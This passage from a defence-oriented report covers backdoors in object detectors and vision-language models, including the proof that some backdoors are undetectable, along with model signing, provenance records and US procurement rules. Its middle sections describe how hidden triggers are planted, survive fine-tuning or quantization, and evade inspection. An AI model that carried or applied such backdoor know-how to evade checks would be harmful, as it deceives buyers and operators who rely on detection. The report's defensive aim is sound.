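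In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) studied detectors that accept typed class names, so a user can ask for "truck" or "launcher" without retraining. Developers can adapt such a detector by leaving its weights alone and training a small set of added numbers. The attacker in this study was a dishonest contractor who planted the backdoor in those added numbers. The contractor trained about 0.2 million of them, compared with 21 to 36 million weights in the two versions of ordinary fine-tuning the researchers tried.

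On a dataset of road vehicles, the model classified 79 percent of marked objects as buses. The contractor had also adapted the model properly, which raised mean average precision on clean images from 61.5 to 64.9, so a customer who compared the two scores would have been satisfied.

The attack worked less well in other cases. In the aerial drone pictures, the closest of the six collections to military use, a trigger meant to make cars vanish only lowered the average precision for cars from 39.8 to 35.2. That test set had just 15 images. On the road vehicles, typing "A Bus" instead of "Bus" cut the attack's success rate from 79 to 4 percent, although Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could prevent this.

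One of the weaker methods in the paper had a 100 percent success rate at hiding buses from the detector, but average precision for buses was 78.6 with or without the trigger, so the trigger had no effect. The success rate was probably high because the detector was already missing buses without the trigger.

Raj and Arora did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. They treat retraining as irrelevant because the customer has outsourced it and the backdoor goes in at the last step. They also added all their triggers digitally.

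| Study | Training after the backdoor was in place | Trigger in the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | New task (Swedish signs) | Probably added digitally |
| *BadEncoder* | New tasks, with the encoder as feature extractor | Tested on image datasets |
| *BadDet+* | Same task, 50 or 100 clean images | Added digitally, and photographed on real signs |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Photographed mug, added digitally |
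| Raj and Arora | None | Added digitally |

None of these studies fine-tuned a backdoored detector on a thousand or more images with new classes and then filmed the trigger on a real vehicle. A defence laboratory could run this test with a known backdoor and its own training procedure, and it shouldn't count fine-tuning as a safeguard until it has done so.

### Backdoors outside the weights

Gu and colleagues note that the most obvious way to build a backdoor is to attach a second network that looks for the trigger and overrides the original network. They ruled this out because in their scenario the buyer chooses the network's structure and the attacker supplies only the weights. Today many buyers download the structure too, either as program code or as a file that describes the whole computation.

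In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in the structure of models that answer questions about images. The two models they tested refused to answer 98.7 to 100 percent of the time when the question contained a chosen trigger word, and their accuracy was unchanged when it did not. The part that recognises the trigger has no trainable parameters, so ordinary fine-tuning does not change it. Fine-tuning could still change how later layers respond to it, but there is no reason to expect this on clean data.

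The triggers in this study were words, whereas a detector that receives only images would need a visual trigger. Briglia and colleagues cite earlier work that built structural backdoors into image classifiers, so the principle extends to vision. But the study's near-perfect success rates come from matching an exact word, which is much easier than recognising a painted pattern on a distant truck.

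Such a backdoor can reach a buyer through an ordinary download. Some models on Hugging Face load only if the user allows the publisher's code to run. Microsoft and Salesforce publish models like this, so the request for permission is not in itself a warning sign.

A backdoor could also sit in the software around the network, which resizes the camera image, discards boxes that score below the threshold, and turns class numbers into names. Changing a few lines of code in any of these steps could hide or mislabel a vehicle even if the network itself worked correctly.

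| Where the backdoor sits | Can the buyer's fine-tuning disturb it? | Does checking the weights for backdoors cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Yes, but often only partly | Yes, though the check may not find it |
| Small set of numbers added during adaptation | Only if the buyer trains them again | Only if the check includes them |
| Weights that misbehave only after rounding | Possibly | Only if the check uses the rounded version |
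| Network structure | Hardly | No |
| Surrounding software | No | No |

A buyer can avoid most structural backdoors by loading the downloaded numbers into network code that it wrote or reviewed itself. It should account for every number in the file, including those that training doesn't change, because a structural backdoor may rely on some of these fixed values. Reading the publisher's code is a weaker safeguard. Briglia and colleagues consider structural backdoors hard to find by reading code alone, particularly in models with many interacting parts.

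### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

All the backdoors described so far leave some trace that a good enough test might find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor need not leave such a trace, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

They compare an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier h, with a dishonest one, which produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. The key lets its owner take any input x and compute a slightly different input for which h′ gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T satisfies

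|Pr[T(h) = "backdoored"] − Pr[T(h′) = "backdoored"]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A scanner used to tell these models apart would have an AUC of practically 0.5.

One version of the theorem applies to any classifier but assumes the tester can only feed in inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, and seeing other triggered inputs doesn't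 help. But this version isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model's internals.

The other version holds even if the tester has the full weights, the structure and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data, is hard. Anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on the rest, which is a weakness a defender could use.

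Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. Most natural forms of the signature backdoor resist fine-tuning in the same way. A developer would soon notice if none of a network's weights changed during training, but might not notice if only a small part stayed fixed. The researchers leave open whether the backdoors that withstand full inspection can also survive further training.

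### The link to adversarial examples

A triggered input in this theorem is an adversarial example that only the key's owner can find. Suppose a perfect training method produced a classifier with no adversarial examples, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor through that method. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient robustness test could pass the robust classifier and fail the backdoored one, because such a test would also detect the backdoor, which is undetectable by assumption.

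The guarantees from randomized smoothing still hold whatever the underlying network contains, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest it as a defence. Smoothing works only against triggers that change the image by less than the guaranteed distance, and a publisher who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes it by more.

Backdoors also overlap with unintended flaws. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A pattern that always makes the model miss tanks is a reason to reject the model, but not proof that anyone tampered with it.

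### What the theorem leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible is too broad in practice, because tests can still find many other backdoors. They note that backdoors planted through poisoned data probably don't belong to the undetectable group, because existing statistical methods can detect them.

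The version that withstands full inspection also covers networks far simpler than a modern detector, which has many layers, all trained. Nobody in the studies above built an undetectable backdoor into an object detector. The signature backdoor would also be hard to use in the field, because it depends on exact input values that printing, distance and camera noise would probably destroy. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make it less fragile, but they don't test this with a camera.

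Nobody has proved the assumptions either. If someone found an efficient way to solve the lattice problems, the proof for that kind of network would no longer hold, and its backdoor might become detectable. The signature-based version would still hold, since it can use any one-way function.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a recent reply, sets a clearer limit for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. To plant a backdoor, such an attacker must get the model to learn a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the model can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the backdoor fails on 2 percent of triggers and misfires on 1 percent of other inputs, the defender's copy will typically be wrong on at most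 2 percent of inputs. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The two results are compatible because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker tampers with the random numbers or the model itself, and Kaneko's proof assumes the attacker does neither. The proof is therefore reassuring for a developer who trains a model in-house on images from outside, where labels are the main risk. It is much less reassuring for someone who downloads finished weights, since the publisher could have set them directly. Kaneko's defender also starts with labelled examples of the trigger,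 perhaps collected after an incident, which a buyer still deciding whether to accept a model usually doesn't have.

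## Verifying that the weights are the ones the publisher released

A buyer of finished weights can at least check that nobody has altered the files since the publisher signed them. The check detects a file that someone has replaced on a model hub or edited in the buyer's own storage. The cryptography is well established and quick to run. It is harder to decide whose signatures to accept and to repeat the check each time the file changes on its way to the drone.

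### The steps of the check

Suppose a team wants to build the detector for cars, trucks and tanks. It downloads a weights file, a configuration file that describes the network, and a short file of class names. The publisher has also posted a signature file, which contains a signed list of the other files with a hash for each. The team then works through these steps:

1. Download every file along with the signature, and don't open the model yet.
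2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file.
3. Compare the results with the list. A changed, missing or extra file counts as a failure.
4. Verify the signature on the list. The publisher made it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the list, this step fails.
5. Find out whose key it is, usually from a certificate, in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to a named person or organisation.
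6. If the publisher uses a public log of signatures, confirm that the log contains this one.
7. Compare the signer with the team's own rule on whose signatures it accepts for this model.
8. If any step fails, or there is no signature, refuse to load the model.

Software may follow a different order. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), documentation for a free signing program, describes verifying the signature before hashing the files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends starting with the signer's identity. The order doesn't affect the result as long as every step passes before anything loads.

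The rule on which signers to accept is easy to neglect, but without it the signature check is nearly worthless, because an attacker can sign a doctored file with their own key. IBM, for example, tells users of one of its models to require a signature from a particular company email address. A military buyer should get that address or key through the contract rather than from the download page, since anyone who can replace the files may also be able to edit the page.

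A failed check also has to stop the model from loading. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that some publishers now sign their models, but checking signatures where models are loaded is still manual. It describes an add-on for server clusters that runs the check automatically before a model starts. The equivalent on a drone would be start-up code that rejects unsigned weights.

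CoSAI recommends checking the weights right after download and again just before loading, because the file may sit in internal storage for months in between. The second check takes little time for a small detector. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds. At that rate, a detector with 3 million weights would take about 0.05 seconds on the same computer.

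### What happens when one weight changes

The simple tank model from the section on crafted images has 10,000 weights, which take up 40,000 bytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. A weight of 0.01 is stored as four bytes, written in hexadecimal as 3C 23 D7 0A. Changing the weight to 0.0101 changes the bytes to 3C 25 7A 78.

Only three bytes in the file differ. The tank's raw score changes by at most 0.0001, too little to show up in an accuracy test. But about half of the hash's 256 bits change, so the hash no longer matches the one in the signed list and the program rejects the file. An attacker would need about 10^77 attempts to find a doctored file with the original hash by trial and error.

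A mismatch does not show how much of the file changed, or why. A faulty disk and a planted backdoor produce the same error message, so the team should keep the rejected file and compare it with a clean copy.

### One signature for the whole release

A detector consists of several files, and signing only the weights leaves the others open to tampering. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing them together, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published in June 2025. In this format, a single signature covers a list of every file's name and hash. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged.

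If the file of class names reads "car, truck, tank" and an intruder swaps the first and last names, the screen will show every tank as a car, although the weights still match their hashes. An acceptance test would reveal the swap only if the intruder made it before the test. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on altered templates and settings outside the signed files. Signing the entire release and verifying it at the time of use prevents that attack, but the study found that publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

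Even a signature meant to cover the whole release can leave out some files. Sigstore's program skips files that belong to Git, a version-control system, and users can exclude others. An auditor should read the list of exclusions, because an attacker can change anything in an excluded folder without causing a mismatch.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived keys

Traditionally, an organisation creates one pair of keys and uses it for years. It can keep the private key in a hardware device that makes signatures without revealing the key. Buyers need only the public key to check signatures, which suits a supplier with a few known customers. But a thief who gains control of the private key can sign anything until buyers learn of the theft and stop accepting the key.

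Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to a login instead. A developer signs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated build system presents its own identity. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Buyers can still verify the signature years later because a public log records when it was made.

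The log arranges its entries in a tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that a signature is among a billion entries, the publisher supplies about 30 intermediate hashes, and the buyer's program uses them to recompute the final hash.

The log lets a publisher discover false signatures but doesn't prevent them. Sigstore's *Threat Model* therefore advises publishers to monitor the log for their own identities and to protect their accounts with two-factor login. A military developer may not want a public record of when it signs models, or to depend on a commercial login. It can instead use its own keys with the OpenSSF format, or run a private copy of Sigstore.

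Weapons stay in service for a long time, so the signature method also has to last. Most signatures today use elliptic-curve keys, which a large enough quantum computer could break. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners of national security systems to list the digital signatures they depend on and to prioritize quantum-resistant signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, because these signatures may be impossible to replace after purchase. US officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography.

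According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, new US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The US Department of War wants all its systems to use them by the end of 2031. The October 2025 version of Sigstore's model-signing program accepts only elliptic-curve keys from hardware devices. These keys are not quantum-resistant, so a US weapons programme probably can't rely on that option for a new purchase. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) demonstrated three prototype upgrades but left open which to adopt and when. The new signatures are 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, which is 45 to 65 times larger but still tiny next to a 12-megabyte weights file.

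### Checking signatures on a closed network

A team on a closed military network can't consult a public log, but it can still verify a signature offline if it brings in the right files. GitHub's instructions for offline checks call for the verification program, the file to be verified, its signature bundle and a "trusted root" file. The bundle contains the certificate and the proof that the signature is in the log. The trusted root contains the signing service's public keys, which the program needs to verify both.

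The trusted root goes out of date because the service changes its keys a few times a year. A computer on the closed network with an old copy will reject signatures made with newer keys. More dangerously, if the service withdraws a stolen key, the computer will keep accepting it until someone brings in a new copy.

Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* tells administrators to copy the root and its checksum into the offline environment at every update. The checksum detects a damaged copy, but anyone who can replace the root in transit can replace the checksum too, so the checksum should travel by a different route.

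A simpler arrangement is to verify the publisher's signature on a connected computer and then sign the files again with a military key. The closed network then needs to accept only that key, and the team that signs the files can also regularly bring in a list of withdrawn models. But an intruder on the connected computer could get a doctored model approved for the whole network, so the computer needs strong protection.

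### Model files that run code

Some model files can run harmful code on the computer that opens them. Many older models use pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what the programmer saved, which can call any function on the computer. A malicious file can therefore delete data, copy secrets or install software while the weights appear to load normally.

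Safetensors, a newer format, removes this ability. The file starts with a list of each table's name, dimensions and position, and the rest is numbers. The loading program only copies the numbers into memory, without following any instructions from the file. A bug in the loading program could still cause trouble, but the risk is much smaller. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, also restrict by default what a pickle file may do, though a developer can switch the restriction off.

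Malicious code in a file is a different danger from a backdoor in the weights. The code runs as soon as someone opens the file, and it could disable the signature check or alter other models. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers and only changes what the detector reports. Storing the weights in the Safetensors format does not remove a backdoor, and a malware scanner that finds no harmful code has not tested for one.

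A buyer can enforce other rules alongside the signature check. CoSAI's example is a ban on pickle files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can convert it on an isolated computer, because conversion requires opening the file.

### Four ways a bad model can arrive

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a particular key or account signed a list containing the hashes of exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the training images were clean, that the publisher trained the model honestly, or that the model withstands adversarial examples. A publisher can add claims to the signed file, such as a test score, but the signature proves only who made those claims.

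Suppose first that a thief with the hub password replaces the weights. The new file doesn't match the list. If the thief also edits the list, its signature is no longer valid, and if the thief signs the new list with another key, the team rejects it under its rule on signers. CoSAI concludes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model, which is right provided buyers run these checks. But a hub can still offer an older version, with valid signatures, that the publisher later withdrew because of a flaw. To catch this, the team must specify the exact version it expects, preferably by its hash.

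Someone who steals the publisher's key can pass every step. With a long-lived key, the buyer depends on the publisher to notice the theft and announce it. With Sigstore, the thief needs the publisher's login, and Sigstore's *Security Model* treats a valid login as sufficient proof of identity. The false signature still has to appear in the log, because the buyer's program should reject certificates that aren't there. A publisher who watches the log can warn buyers and identify the affected files. That may take days, so for an important model a buyer could wait before deployment and ask the publisher to confirm the hash by telephone.

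Weights also pass verification if a dishonest publisher plants a backdoor before signing them, and no improvement in signing would change that. The signature is still useful as evidence afterwards, because it makes the release hard for the publisher to deny. CoSAI expects buyers to stop trusting a publisher who makes false claims. That prospect discourages a company that wants repeat business, but it does little to deter an intelligence service that needs the backdoor to work only once.

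In the last case the publisher is honest, but somebody poisoned the images before training, perhaps with the painted red star described earlier. The signature is valid, and neither the publisher nor the buyer knows about the poisoning. If someone later discovers it, the hashes help the buyer find every copy of the affected model. To find models built from it, the buyer also needs a record of how each one was made, which the next section covers.

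### New files need new signatures

The deployed weights are rarely the ones the publisher signed. Fine-tuning changes their values, conversion to another format rearranges them, and quantization rounds them. After any of these steps, the weights file no longer matches its entry in the publisher's list.

The team should verify the publisher's signature before fine-tuning, sign the fine-tuned model, and sign again after converting it for the drone. Each new signature should refer to the hash of the previous file, so that an auditor can trace the model back to the published weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that every party that alters a model, including a firm that only compresses it, needs to sign for its own contribution.

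A signature on the compressed file shows who produced it, but not that it came from the right original. The direct way to check the file's origin is to repeat the compression and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether outsiders could do this for popular compressed models on Hugging Face, most of them language models. None of the 198 models came with a record of the compiler and processor settings used, so the recorded information alone was not enough to repeat the compression.

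Those settings matter because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. Rounding after the multiplication gives 1.02 − 1.02 = 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0001. When the rounding happens depends on the processor and a compiler setting, and such small differences can change which rounded value the program stores.

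Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of the models, half at roughly 4 bits per weight and half at 8. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files. When they added the compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. So the problem is largely missing records. A military team that compresses its own detector can record these settings and have a second team repeat the compression on another computer.

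The second team should require an exact match. Liu and Tsai estimate that random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could be indistinguishable from ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit. In a detector with 3 million weights, 0.2 percent is 6,000 weights.

Even an exact match doesn't rule out every problem with compression:

| What went wrong | Result of repeating the compression with a clean program |
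|---|---|
| Someone altered the compressed file | Hashes differ |
| The original compression program was tampered with | Hashes differ |
| Someone chose harmful sample inputs to guide the rounding | Hashes match if the second team uses the same inputs |
| The publisher trained the weights to misbehave after rounding | Hashes match |

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) shows that a compromised compression program can plant a backdoor while leaving the original weights untouched, so checking the original file would not reveal it.

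The last problem, a backdoor designed to appear only after rounding, is harder to catch. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with such a backdoor in small image classifiers. At 32 bits, the model scored about 83 percent on clean images, the same as a comparison model, and its backdoor stayed dormant. At 8 bits, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The publisher's signature and every hash could be valid and the compression done correctly, which is another reason to test the converted file.

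Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly than compression, because graphics processors often add numbers in a varying order and the small rounding differences build up over thousands of updates. To check fine-tuning, a buyer usually has to rely on signed records of the data, code and settings.

### Changes after loading

A check on the stored file can't detect a change made after the weights are loaded into memory. In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report that the security firm Eclypsium had altered the weights of running chatbots on an Nvidia computing platform. One altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign of it.

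The attacker needed access to a network that reaches certain support chips in the server, and some security settings had to be turned off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. Two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

Eclypsium attacked chatbots, but a detector's weights are also numbers in memory, so the same kind of change should be possible on a server that analyses drone video. The attack is less of a concern for a small drone, which probably has no such support chips and is hard to reach over a network in flight.

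Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry narrows the gap between checking the weights and using them by hashing them as they arrive in the graphics processor's memory. It runs up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that any tampering happens before the weights get there, so Sentry wouldn't catch a later change unless the operator repeated the check during use. Even then, an intruder who can write to memory might be able to alter the checking program as well. An evaluator should ask the supplier which memory protections are enabled in the delivered configuration, and have someone confirm the answer on the actual server.

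## Tracing how the weights were made, and what buyers and governments require

A signature links a file to its publisher, but a buyer needs further records to know which images and code produced the weights. The supplier writes most of these records, so the buyer has to trust any entry it cannot check independently. Governments have begun to demand such records, and some also ban models from particular countries, whatever the records contain.

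### Attestations, bills of materials and lineage

An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody produced a file. For a training run, it lists the hashes of the images, the script, the starting weights and the finished weights. Ideally, the service that ran the job writes it automatically. SLSA, a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how hard such statements are to forge. At its lowest build level, the supplier only has to provide a statement. At the next level, a hosted service signs it, and at the level above that, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the jobs it runs.

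An attestation can still be incomplete, because a service that records only the declared inputs will miss any extra images the script downloads during the run. A buyer can compare the listed hashes with the files, read the script, and ask the contractor to train on a machine without an internet connection.

A bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a product, usually written by the supplier. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would require a detailed one from Pentagon contractors. For each model, a contractor would list the name, version, supplier, origin, lineage and an "integrity reference", normally a hash. Each dataset would also need its creator, country of origin and processing history. The contractor would have to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request, so if someone found poisoned data in a public image collection,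 the Pentagon could quickly learn which products used that collection.

The weakness of Bynum's draft is that nobody has to verify the entries. It calls for the stored lists to be digitally signed and hashed, which protects them from later changes but doesn't ensure that the entries are true. It also calls for performance figures such as accuracy and latency, but not for results under attack.

A lineage record traces the model from the base weights to the final version, and each party that changes the file adds an entry. The obvious lie is to hide the base model, for example by claiming to have trained a network from scratch. A buyer can test that claim by comparing the delivered weights with those of public models:

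similarity = (w·v) / (|w| × |v|)

Here w and v are the weights of the same layer in two models, and |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Identical layers score 1. Unrelated layers with weights centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of weights. For a million weights that is 0.001, so a score of 0.9 would be very hard to explain by chance. A low score is weaker evidence that two models are unrelated, because a dishonest contractor can reorder the network's internal units, which lowers the score without changing the network's answers. The contractor can also train a new network to imitate the old one's answers, a method called distillation, which produces a copy that shares no weights with the original.

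### A record for the car, truck and tank detector

A contractor might fill in the record for the running example as follows, if it used an image set like TNO's:

| Entry | What the contractor writes | How the buyer can check | Rests on trust alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Public YOLO release, with version and hash | Compare the hash with the publisher's signed list | No |
| Pretraining images | COCO, 118,000 images | Repeat the pretraining | Yes, in practice |
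| Pretraining code and settings | The publisher's public code | Repeat the pretraining | Yes, in practice |
| Fine-tuning images | 1,456 photographs, each with a hash | Compare hashes and inspect the images | No |
| Image sources | Web address and download date for each | Look up archived copies of some pages | Partly |
| Labels | 2,438 boxes, drawn by an outside firm | Have a second person label a sample | No |
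| Fine-tuning run | 30 passes, no other data, with script and settings | Repeat the run | Yes, unless the buyer repeats it |
| People with access | Four named engineers | Read the access logs, which the contractor also keeps | Yes |
| Conversion for the drone | 8-bit rounding, with compiler settings | Repeat it and compare hashes | No |
| Test results | F1 of 94 percent on clean images | Test on the buyer's own images | No |

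The entries on pretraining are the most troubling, because they cover the stage at which a publisher could plant a backdoor. The claim that the contractor used no other data is also hard to check, since no hash can show that the list is complete.

### Repeating the training

The most direct check is to run the training again and compare the results. Fine-tuning for thirty passes over 1,456 images means processing 43,680 images, which should take one graphics card less than a day. Pretraining on COCO for 300 passes, a common setting, means processing 35.4 million images, or about 810 times as many.

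Repeating a training run rarely gives identical weights, because of the rounding differences described in the previous section. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that avoids this problem. The trainer computes at higher precision than the final weights need, rounds at set steps, and logs the rounding decisions for an auditor to follow. Using this log, auditors with other types of graphics card reproduced a ResNet-50's weights exactly. The trainer has to keep the log from the start, so the method can't help with weights that are already on a hub.

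An exact match between the original weights and those from a repeated training run would show that the listed data and code produced the original weights, but not that the data was clean. Any poisoned data would affect both runs in the same way.

### Proofs of training

A buyer may not be able to afford to repeat the whole training run, or the publisher may refuse to share the data. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a check that requires less computation. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the images. The verifier then reruns the training for some of the intervals and checks that each ends close to the saved weights.

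If a run has 100 intervals and the verifier repeats ten at random, the check takes a tenth of the computation of the original training but misses a single faked interval 90 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues therefore suggested repeating the intervals in which the weights changed most, but *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) describes forged logs that still passed the check and took less work to make than actually training the model.

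Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test based on memorisation. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just seen, so the weights saved at each stage should do slightly better on the examples logged for that stage. With this and other tests, they caught all the forgeries published up to then. But a few hundred unlisted images among 118,000 would probably have too small an effect to detect, and the poisoning experiments suggest that a few hundred can be enough to poison a model.

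Cryptographic proofs make cheating much harder. The trainer commits to a dataset, then proves that training on it produced the weights, without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that a proof for a small image classifier with 10 million weights takes 130 milliseconds to check, but producing it takes about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images. At that speed, proving the fine-tuning run in the example would take 28 days, and proving 300 passes over COCO would take 63 years. Newer methods may be faster, but a detector processes much larger images than that classifier did, which increases the proving time.

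### Training on hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors contain a secret key and can run a program in a protected area of memory. The processor hashes the program as it loads and uses the key to sign a report containing the hash. If the program also hashes its training images and finished weights, the report links the program, images and weights, so the buyer can check how they are connected without repeating any training.

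Protected hardware adds much less computing time than a cryptographic proof. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of under 7 percent for typical language-model queries on protected Nvidia hardware. That figure is for using a model, so the slowdown for training a detector could differ.

The signatures can be trusted only if nobody has extracted the signing key. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a device built for less than $1,000 could read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to forge reports, including reports that vouched for Nvidia graphics processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest publisher has if it uses its own machines. Signed hardware reports are therefore more trustworthy when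 somebody other than the publisher, such as a reputable cloud company, operates the hardware.

### Binding US rules

The US defence authorisation act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must cover model tampering, supply-chain attacks and model files that run harmful code, and must set standards for testing and auditing.

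The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is more important for suppliers. It orders a security framework that covers data poisoning and tampering, and it defines the protected technology to include weights, training data and evaluation software. The Pentagon must then use its procurement rules to make contractors follow the framework. Congress set a deadline for a progress report but not for the framework. It also told the Pentagon to consider the drawbacks of slowing AI development and to give priority to the most capable systems. A small vehicle detector might therefore face lighter requirements than a large language model, although the same section calls for security proportionate to the harm tampering could do.

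Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the standards for future models must include documentation of how developers made them. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the Pentagon may apply this part with less attention to safety than the text suggests, but it agrees with Congress about cybersecurity.

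Section 6603 of the NDAA, the provision closest to this subject, applies to the intelligence agencies. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it calls for standards for testing publicly available models hosted on classified systems, for uses including object detection and recognition. The agencies must also document where data came from and keep testing, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

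The main text on weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, which binds the department but isn't a statute. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Patches and painted trucks fit that description. Changes to a system after its initial testing require new tests, so an earlier approval doesn't automatically cover an updated classifier. But the directive sets no limit on attack success rates and requires no particular check on pretrained weights.

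### The fiscal 2027 proposals

Congress may tighten these rules, but as of mid-November 2026 it had not passed the fiscal 2027 defense policy act. The House approved its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate failed to open debate. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain.

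The May subcommittee text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, published by the House Armed Services Committee, would require Directive 3000.09 to be revised within a year. The new policy would also cover software that recommends targets to people, and would have to address auditability, traceability and the rapid fielding of changed models. A separate section would set up a registry of model versions, with adversarial testing and supply-chain assessments. It would apply only to platforms shared across the Pentagon, not those built for a single program or mission, so a detector inside one type of drone would probably be excluded. The same section sets a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for the tests.

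The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which MeriTalk lists among the provisions the House passed. In the May text, the programme covers weaknesses found during development and testing as well as failures in the field. Contractors who reported in good faith would be protected from retaliation.

Bynum submitted the bill-of-materials amendment to this same bill in June. The House had already included a software bill of materials for AI in its version of the previous year's act, according to The Record. A buyer can't rely on either proposal in place of a contract clause, because neither has become law.

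### Advice, and rules outside the United States

The 2025 *AI Data Security* guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners is advisory. In addition to the hashes and signed records described earlier, it encourages buyers to seek assurances from suppliers of datasets and foundation models. An assurance gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but the buyer still has to rely on the supplier's word.

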